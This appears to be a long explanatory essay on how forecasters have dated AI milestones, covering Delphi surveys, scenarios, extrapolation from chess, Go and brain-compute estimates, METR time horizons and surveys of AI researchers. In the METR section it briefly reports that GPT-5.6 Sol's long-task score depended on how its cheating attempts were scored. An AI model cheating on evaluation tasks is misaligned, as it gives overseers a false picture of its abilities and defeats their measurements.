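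The comparison partly answers a question the RAND study left open, which is how far apart the dates of two good panels might be. If the German experts had given completely different years, readers would have had reason to ignore both sets. Agreement is weaker evidence, because scientists in both countries read the same journals and can make the same mistakes. A comparison between countries in 2019 would not have revealed the error about generative AI if experts everywhere had shared it.

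Kuwahara and colleagues also acknowledged that specialists tend to be too optimistic about developments they are working on, so the teams recommended also asking well-informed people from outside each specialism. Some German critics thought that Delphi surveys suited Japan but not Europe, where scientists had more freedom to choose their own research. The German research minister, Paul Krüger, wrote in a foreword that the results were "not the truth", and hoped that people in industry, universities and government would discuss them.

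A long list of dated topics is useful for that purpose because officials can see which technologies experts consider both important and close, and which ones need new laws. In the 2019 survey, for example, 77% of respondents thought that a system for drafting legislation with AI would need legal changes before Japan could use it. A few broad scenarios can't give that much detail about hundreds of technologies.

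### Scenarios instead of dates

The British Government Office for Science and the OECD wrote scenarios for AI in 2030 without assigning probabilities or median dates.

The 2019 survey shows why an official might prefer scenarios to a median date. Someone who relied on the survey's median would have expected natural-sounding text generators in Japan in about 2029, and could reasonably have left the rules on school essays and copyright until later in the 2020s. A set of scenarios that included rapid progress would have led the official to ask what to do if such tools arrived by 2023. The official would only have needed to think this likely enough to prepare for.

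Scenarios help only if their writers imagine the right possibilities. The 2019 panel imagined machines that generated text and images, but gave them a late date and a low priority. Scenario writers advised by the same experts might have left them out. NISTEP's *Comparative Analysis of Backcast and Forecast in S&T Foresight 2019* describes a related problem. People who started with the society they wanted and worked backwards tended to miss basic technologies with no obvious application, while those who started with the technology were more likely to include them.

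Scenarios are also very hard to prove wrong. The British and OECD sets each cover such a wide range that one of their scenarios will almost certainly resemble 2030. This makes them safe for planning, but people can learn little from them afterwards. The mistake about generative AI is visible only because NISTEP published a predicted year.

Japan now combines the two approaches. For the twelfth survey, 46 researchers, officials and people from industry wrote twelve scenarios for about 2045 to 2055, and 40 members of the public commented on the drafts. Okamura and colleagues describe four themes, each with a growth, a collapse and a transformation scenario. In one collapse scenario, people depend on AI so much that they lose their creativity. In the transformation scenarios, robots do 70% of the work and people choose to keep the rest.

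Unlike the British and OECD scenarios, these scenarios start from the futures that young people and other citizens said they wanted, and the transformation scenarios describe a society worth aiming for. They can help a government decide what AI should be for, but not judge how capable it is likely to be in 2030. The Delphi dates appear beside them as examples of relevant technologies, so the survey's two halves are only loosely linked.

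Combining scenarios and dated topics more closely would help officials. They could use the scenarios to test their plans against slow and rapid progress, and the dated topics to see which was happening. If several topics forecast for around 2030 had already come true by 2023, as happened with the 2019 list, that would be a strong sign that the faster scenarios deserved more attention. Publishing the full distribution of answers would also show officials how many experts expected an early arrival.

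It is less clear how much officials use either kind of exercise. Cuhls reports that one criticism in a review of Japan's tenth survey was that policymakers were unaware of the survey. At least some people in government have read the twelfth. *Outlook for Future Technological Progress*, a set of slides from Japan's communications ministry, reproduces material from it as the ministry's own view of future technology.

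## How do forecasters extrapolate a date from past progress?

The experts in Japan's surveys used their own judgement to choose a year. Trend extrapolation replaces part of that judgement with a measurement. The forecaster chooses a measure of progress, fits a trend to its past values, decides what value would count as reaching the milestone, and extends the trend to find the date when it reaches that value.

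If the measure is now *m*, doubles every *d* months and must reach *M*, the wait is *d* × log₂(*M*/*m*) months. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. That forecast will be about three years too early if the milestone needs a ten-thousandfold increase, or ten years too early if each doubling takes two years instead of one.

Any of the four steps can go wrong. The measure may not track the ability that matters, progress may speed up or slow down, and the chosen value may be too low or too high. Even a correct date is only when a machine could reach the milestone, since somebody still has to build the machine.

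### Chess

Chess suits this method because the Elo system rates programs and people on the same scale, based on their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. In *Figure from ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec charted the rise of computer chess from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average of about 46 points a year. For Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast to come true, ratings would have had to rise about four times as fast.

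At a party in 1968, John McCarthy told David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, that a computer program would beat him at chess within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, because he had seen no conceptual progress in two decades. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in a formal match until 1977, when CHESS 4.5 began doing well. He beat its successor, CHESS 4.7, in 1978.

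A trend line would have favoured Levy too. In Creative Computing (1984), he put the best programs of 1974 just above 1600, while his own rating was about 2380 on the slightly different international scale. A rise from 800 to 1600 in eighteen years is about 44 points a year. At that pace, programs would have reached Levy's level in about 1992 and Bobby Fischer's final rating of 2780 in about 2001. According to *ComputerChess History*, the computer Deep Thought beat Levy in all four games of a match in December 1989. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The projected dates are three or four years late, a small error for a forecast made so far ahead. But nobody could have drawn the line so precisely in 1974, because programs had played in human tournaments only since 1967 and the earlier ratings are estimates.

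The line was fairly straight because of how chess programs work. To look one more half-move (one player's turn) ahead, a program must examine about six times as many positions, even if it skips move sequences that cannot matter. In experiments in the early 1980s, each extra half-move added very roughly 200 rating points. Moravec attributed the rise especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Since 6⁹ is about ten million, this increase would have allowed nine more half-moves, or 1,800 points, nearly the whole gain. The close match is partly luck, because extra search helped less at greater depths and Moravec also credited a handful of good ideas. Still, forecasters had a sound reason to expect the line to continue as long as computers kept getting faster.

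Experts who considered how well programs understood chess were less sure. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a panel at a 1984 computing conference that could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead estimated how many moves ahead a champion-level program would have to look, and when computers would be fast enough. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reports that the forecast he published in 1990 was 1998, which was one year late. Deep Thought's designers also reasoned from speed, and wrote in 1990 that a successor might beat the champion as early as 1992, five years before one did.

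The date also depended on IBM, which funded Deep Blue's specialised chips because it wanted the recognition. A program on a personal computer did not beat a reigning world champion in a match until 2006. A forecaster who correctly extrapolated the strength of ordinary computers could therefore have predicted the milestone nine years late.

### Go

Extrapolation worked much less well for Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so looking just four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion sequences, far more than in chess. A chess program can also roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces, but nobody could write a comparably good rule for Go.

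In 1997, soon after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best people at Go. Programs were then improving slowly and still lost to keen amateurs. In 2006, the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program judges a move by playing many partly random games from it and counting the wins. Programs then began to gain about one amateur grade a year.

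Forecasters shortened their estimates accordingly. In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer, predicted a machine of world-champion strength within ten years. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the recent trend and thought programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. In 2014, Coulom also suggested about ten years, but said he didn't like making predictions.

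AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European Go champion in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in 2017.

AlphaGo kept the tree search but added neural networks. One network, trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, picked out moves worth considering. Another, trained on AlphaGo's games against itself, estimated who was winning. As a result, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. DeepMind rated its largest version about 1,200 points above Coulom's program, and a version on a single machine about 960 points above it. Extra hardware during play explains only about a fifth of the 1,200-point gap, although training the networks also took a lot of computing power.

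The record of Go programs up to 2013 contained no sign of this because none of them worked that way. The evidence came from image recognition, where neural networks had made sudden progress in 2012. By the end of 2014, two research groups had trained neural networks to predict strong players' moves. Someone who knew about this work had good reason to expect a win in less than ten years, but little basis for saying how much less. Hsu's forecast came true on time, but he had expected the machine to win by brute force, as Deep Blue did.

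### The computing power of a brain

Moravec and Kurzweil also tried to predict when machines would match people in general ability. No rating scale covers everything people do, so they measured computing power and used that of the human brain as the threshold.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec began with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement. He estimated that it processes about ten million-point images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per point to do similar work, so matching the retina would take about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap computers to reach this in the 2020s.

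Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had independently measured Kasparov's efficiency, so almost any figure would have seemed plausible. In 2009, a program on a mobile phone won a tournament with a grandmaster-level performance while examining about a ten-thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue. By Moravec's reasoning, either human players are extremely inefficient or the brain is much less powerful than he thought. A simpler explanation is that the computing power needed for a task depends heavily on the program.

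Kurzweil counted connections between nerve cells instead. He assumed 100 billion cells, 1,000 connections per cell and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In 1999 he calculated that $2,000 of specialised chips could do about 2 billion of these calculations a second, and that the number would double every year. He expected a cheap computer to match the brain in 2020, after 23 doublings.

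Kurzweil based his confidence on what he called the "law of accelerating returns", which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticises. He believed that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years by the middle and every year by the end. But the computing power that a dollar buys has grown more slowly since the mid-2000s. If it doubled every two years, his 23 doublings would take until 2043.

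Neuroscientists don't agree on how much of the activity inside a nerve cell a computer would have to reproduce. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. But he also saw a chance of up to 10% that it would take more than 10²¹. The second figure is a million times the first, and computing power would take about forty years to grow that much if it doubled every two years.

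Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. If one instruction is roughly one arithmetic operation, supercomputers passed his threshold in about 2005, and by 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 came close to it. But reaching the threshold was not enough to produce a machine that could match a person at most intellectual work, because the supercomputers of 2005 lacked the software.

Ajeya Cotra tried to deal with this in a 2020 draft report, also for Open Philanthropy, by estimating how much computation it would take to *train* a sufficiently capable system. Her reference points ran from roughly 10²⁴ operations, for one human childhood and youth, to about 10⁴¹, for the whole evolution of animals with nervous systems. Her median date was about 2050. Training is a better measure because modern AI systems get their abilities from it. But the range is so wide that the date depends mostly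 on how much weight the forecaster gives each reference point.

### METR's time horizons

Forecasters who wanted to measure AI's abilities directly had trouble finding a test that stayed useful for long. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that a test can compare models only while their scores are not close to 0% or 100%. Models now improve so quickly that they pass through this range before a long trend can emerge.

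METR, a non-profit organisation, introduced time horizons to put easy and hard tests on one scale. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It has each AI model attempt every task six times, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

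A simple version of the curve is *p* = 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human and *h* is the 50% horizon. Success is 80% when *t* is a quarter of *h*. This fits the data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), where the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon and both grew at the same rate. If the formula held at higher reliability, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

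METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), tested 11 models released since 2019 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The best model in early 2025 had a horizon of about one hour. Reaching a month of human work, or 167 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. At seven months each, that would happen in mid-2029. The paper gave an 80% confidence interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, and a date as early as the start of 2027 if the faster pace of 2024–2025 continued.

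The main choice in fitting the trend is now which years to include. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. After METR corrected an error in March, the figure since 2023 became about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The fast pace may not last or apply everywhere. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes it partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from tasks with checkable results. Companies could expand this training quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computing, but not once it became a large part. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of AI ability, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where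 computers can check the answers.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were barely easier for AI than ones taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were passing through the easier range, but not the later growth from about 3 hours in August 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026.

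So far, people who expected the slower pace to return have been wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits her forecasts for 2026. When she made them, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, she felt her forecasts were "much too conservative". By May, METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours.

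METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models failed. Shorter measurements are also very uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate also depended on how METR scored cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. R&D World reports that discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and that METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

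The growth rate is more dependable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of treating uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size is about 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by only five months at the recent pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger human participants did the harder tasks, a possible bias that the paper did not test.

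### Do the horizons apply to real work?

Critics of METR mostly object to the measure itself. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care put into the tasks but argued that human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus raised the same two cautions as the British Government Office for Science, about partial reliability and the use of a single type of task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and used unrealistic tasks. For example, a computer can score every task automatically, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few.

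METR accepts much of this. It found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. A trend in software horizons can therefore show that AI is improving quickly without giving a date for AI that can do most jobs.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's horizons with data on real research tasks inside AI companies. He estimated that AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and an expert in the particular area might be up to ten times faster. Naam also found that the 80% task length at OpenAI was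 growing much more slowly than METR's trend.

Time horizons appear to grow faster when measured at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Assuming typical tasks in these groups take three and six hours, fitting curves like METR's gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 17 in October. These estimates are rough, especially the 80% horizons, which lie well outside the range of the data. But they suggest that Naam and METR can both be right, because the agents improved greatly on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

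*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. But newer models came "borderline above the bar" on these judgement tasks, compared with "clearly below" a year earlier, so AI was improving at judgement too, though nobody could yet fit a trend to it.

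### When will AI complete eight-hour tasks?

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters (chosen for their strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments), and 2037 for the general public.

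When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 8 hours would take log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings, or about 17 months at METR's original pace and 10 months at the faster one. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which left about 1.4 doublings to reach 8 hours.

| Starting point | Date of 8-hour horizon, doubling every 7 months | Date of 8-hour horizon, doubling every 4 months |
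|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, 20 April 2026 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
| 3.1 hours, 8 May 2026 | February 2027 | October 2026 |

The horizon only appeared to double in eighteen days because METR measures models one at a time, and the record stays flat between releases and then jumps. The jump still shows how much an extrapolated date can depend on when the forecaster starts counting.

All four dates are earlier than the panel's medians. The panel also forecast what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. To reach 8 hours in 2030 from there, the horizon would have to double only every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' medians, 3.5 hours and 2028, imply a doubling every 10 to 20 months. The median on each question may come from a different person, so no individual necessarily had these growth rates in mind.

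A forecaster could reasonably have expected a later date than the trend gave, because progress might slow down or METR might run out of suitable tasks before it could confirm an eight-hour horizon at 80%. The second concern was justified, since by October 2026 METR had published no 80% figure for any newer leading model, according to Metavert. But the experts' medians implied a very sharp slowdown, and there was little sign of one. Naam's comparisons imply 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's on METR's scale. He derived these from a general index of AI ability instead of direct tests, so they are weak evidence that AI has already reached the milestone, but stronger evidence that 2030 was too late.

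## What dates have surveys of AI researchers given for particular tasks?

The experts who expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2030 were forecasting one measured trend. Since 2016, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI has asked researchers to predict when AI will be able to do dozens of tasks, from folding laundry to composing a hit song. Many of the dates they gave were within ten years, and evaluators have already compared them with events. Michie's 1972 survey asked only about intelligence at the adult human level, so its forecasts took decades to check.

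Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has led the survey since it began. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round. In May and June 2016, the team contacted 1,634 authors of papers at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 round surveyed authors at the same two conferences and got 738 replies (17%). For 2023, Grace and colleagues added four venues and got 2,778 replies (15%). Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

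*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences. The researchers who ran it reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so its dates are hard to compare with those from the other surveys.

A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In 2023, researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The survey therefore probably underrepresents people close to the leading laboratories, although the task questions are about what those laboratories could do. Citation counts had no significant effect on dates for general human-level AI, which is weak evidence that the shortage of highly cited researchers did not skew the forecasts much.

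Forecasts varied more with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America. By 2023, the forecast from respondents from Asia was only 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

### From three answers to one date

The curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each respondent's three answers is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. If *G*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that a task will be feasible within *t* years, the published date is when the average for all *n* respondents, *F*(*t*), reaches 50%:

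*F*(*t*) = [*G*₁(*t*) + *G*₂(*t*) + … + *G*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

Averaging respondents' forecasts gives a confident minority a lot of influence over the earliest dates in the combined forecast. If one respondent in ten is certain that a task is a year away and the other nine are certain that it is thirty years away, the group's 10% date is next year. The 2023 round gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, but a typical respondent may not have thought the chance was that high.

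### Ten tasks and what happened to them

The published dates combine answers to the year and probability forms of the question. Levermore (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander have done the most to grade the forecasts, but both used only the answers to the year form. The table gives both the combined and the year-only dates for 2016. The 2022 dates come from Alexander's June 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*.

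| Task (shortened) | 2016 date, both forms | 2016 date, year question | 2022 date, year question | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Not reached by mid-2023. |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | Reached in 2019, when a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals. |
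| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | Robots could fold clothes by 2025, but generally more slowly than shop staff. |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | 2021 | 2025 | Disputable. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals in 2018, but it received game data instead of video. |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | Reached by the mid-2020s. |
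| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | Reached in 2021. |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | Reached with ChatGPT, in late 2022 or 2023. |
| Compose and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | 2026 | 2029 | Hard to judge. AI-generated songs had entered some specialist American charts by 2025. |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | Reached in 2025. |
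| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | Largely reached in 2026, though people still choose most of the problems. |

Respondents in 2016 gave dates that were too early for games and household robots, and too late for writing, programming and mathematics. Their errors in mathematics were by far the largest. But the 2022 respondents gave a date for the Putnam competition 24 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had, which was only about two years too late.

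The date for *Angry Birds* may not be an error, although it looks like the worst of the early ones. The survey asks what leading laboratories could do within a year, not what they have done. They had little reason to spend a year on *Angry Birds*, so the lack of a winning program is weak evidence that they couldn't have built one.

### How much the score depends on the judge

Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the year that a laboratory might need, he compared what AI had publicly done by then with the probability respondents had given for 5.5 years. The median answers gave only the years for 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities, so he rounded down. If respondents put a 10% chance at five years and a 50% chance at ten, he counted their forecast as 10%.

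He judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 tasks, and estimated that respondents had expected about nine. The first version of his analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave a Brier score of 0.19, and a revised version gave 0.21. Both are better than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would score. He found that the score would have been worse if all the respondents' dates had been 1.5 times as distant or 1.5 times as close.

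Both versions count ten tasks as reached, so at least two verdicts must have changed, in opposite directions. One of these changes could account for the whole difference in the average score. If a task had a 10% forecast, changing its verdict from "not reached" to "reached" raises its score from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks. The opposite change would not have affected the average if the forecast for that task was 50%.

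Other verdicts are also open to question. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a good school essay. Alexander counted this task as reached later that year. Both men judged that AI had not beaten professional testers at every Atari game, although DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari test in 2020. One defence is that Atari consoles had hundreds of other games. Counting both tasks as reached makes the score 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

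Levermore acknowledged the problem by giving a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks reached. If only the verdicts on tasks with 10% forecasts changed, a count of 7 would give a score of about 0.14, which would suggest considerable skill, while a count of 15 would give about 0.34, which would be worse than guessing.

Even if every verdict is right, a score of 0.21 is stronger evidence of skill at forecasting the overall pace of progress than at forecasting which tasks would come first. Someone who also expected nine successes, but had no idea which, could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22. Of the 20 tasks that respondents gave a 10% to 49% chance, AI had achieved six, or 30%. Of the seven they gave a 50% to 89% chance, it had achieved three, or 43%. Levermore saw slight evidence of skill at ranking tasks because a single random reshuffle of the forecasts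 scored worse, at 0.31. Under his rounding rule, however, the average over all possible reshuffles is about 0.27, and part of the penalty for reshuffling comes from attaching confident forecasts to the wrong tasks.

### Why did respondents give future dates to things AI could already do?

The 2016 dates at first impressed Alexander. By his count, respondents had been too early on six tasks and too late on six, and *Angry Birds* was the only one outside their 90% confidence interval. They had even predicted that AI would write good school essays in 2023.

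That last forecast, for school essays, was right if one uses the answers to the year question, which gave 2023. But the date Grace and colleagues published, based on both questions, was 2026, about three years too late.

The 2022 results puzzled Alexander much more. Grace had kept every task from the first round, including some that AI had already done. Respondents gave a date of 2027 for poker, eight years after Pluribus, and 2025 for simple Python programs, four years after AI could write them. For all eleven tasks that Alexander considered reached by mid-2023, the 2022 survey's date was too late. The order in which respondents expected AI to reach the tasks correlated only weakly, at 0.1 to 0.2, with the order in which it did.

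Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so looked for a harder meaning in the question. Alexander tested this with five tasks that, in his judges' view, ChatGPT first performed about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had no reason to look for a harder meaning in those questions, but they still expected the tasks to take between four and ten years. This is good evidence that confusion about the question was not the main problem.

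Some of the grading was also generous. Pluribus beat professionals at a table of six, which is not quite the same as winning a tournament with thousands of entrants. One of the five tasks credited to ChatGPT was to explain a program's moves in any computer game in a way that seemed complete to a layperson, and probably no system could do that in 2022. Respondents who read these tasks strictly could reasonably have given later dates, although a strict reading would not explain a late date for sorting a list in Python.

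Alexander's preferred explanation is that most respondents had no settled opinion and made up an answer on the spot. His list of 2022 medians supports this, with 16 of the 32 tasks exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. The tasks at five years have little in common. They include poker, laundry, amateur-level translation and the Putnam competition.

He also suggests that people choose a number of years for the signal it sends. He compares this with "Platt's Law", Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always seem to put transformative AI about thirty years away. Someone who wants to call a problem hard but not hopeless might say "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. If the event comes in 2023, the first answer will look much better than the second, though the same habit produced both. Over the six years between rounds, the typical date moved three years later. It would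 have moved six years if people had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

That average combines two patterns. The forecast dates for all nine tasks that respondents in 2016 had dated to 2022 or earlier moved four to eight years later. Some of this shift was reasonable, since a forecaster has to choose a new date when the old one passes without the event. The dates for the fifteen tasks originally dated to 2026 typically moved by only one year, despite six years of rapid progress in transcribing speech and answering questions.

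A simpler explanation for much of this is that many respondents didn't know what AI could do outside their own specialism. The survey assigns tasks at random, so a specialist in robot arms might have to estimate when AI will win at poker. If this explanation is right, the 2022 results show that researchers who publish at leading conferences aren't necessarily well informed about AI as a whole.

### One event, two dates

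Forecasts for individual tasks also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2016, respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of producing a Top 40 song gave a median of ten years. Those asked for the probability within ten years gave a median of 27.5%, not 50%. Levermore compared the two questions for ten tasks and found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. The effect is less consistent for individual tasks than the large gap for general human-level AI might suggest.

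The probability question may produce later dates partly because respondents take the time spans it gives them (10, 20 and 50 years) as a hint about which dates are reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that this is the reason.

The survey's terms for "every task" and "every occupation" are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. The dates given for these two milestones have differed in all three published rounds.

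| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes besides confusion between feasibility and adoption. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Before they estimate when full automation will happen, they have to estimate when four particular jobs will be automated and name one they expect to be among the last.

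The questions asked before the one about full automation seem a plausible cause, because someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably choose a later date for all jobs. In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Fear of disruption seems less likely to explain much, since few people would expect it to delay AI by seventy years. Researchers could test the first explanation by asking some respondents about full automation without the earlier questions.

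A third method gives some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI in 2023 and far from the 93 years for full automation. But this method covers one area at a time, and the last part of the work may be the hardest.

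### What a median tells a reader

Small changes in wording can move the median date by decades, which suggests that researchers don't have a firm belief about when machines will outperform people. The median is better understood as a summary of how people answer a particular question. "Researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" is misleading because the same survey could support a headline with 2116.

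Grace accepts that the predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. She argues in the *FAQ* that they are still worth asking for, because every AI policy already depends on someone's guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. Gordon and Helmer had defended Delphi in much the same way. This argument justifies consulting the survey, but not planning around a single year from it.

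Changes between survey rounds are more informative than the dates themselves, since the questions' wording stays almost the same. In 2022, the combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 37 years away. A year later, even the question format that produces later dates gave 34 years. Researchers really had come to expect HLMI sooner, probably because of ChatGPT and the models that followed it.

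Respondents may not have worked out what the new models implied. The combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the dates for the 32 individual tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates, although the HLMI date was earlier. This isn't strictly contradictory, because HLMI depends on the hardest tasks, many of which are not on the list. But it suggests that respondents reacted to a general impression of faster progress more than they reconsidered what AI still had to learn.

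## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress since 2021?

Many of the researchers who answered Grace's 2022 survey seem to have made up their dates on the spot. People who forecast for prizes or to protect their reputations have more reason to think before they answer. Since 2021, several organisers have asked such people for probabilities about AI over the next few years.

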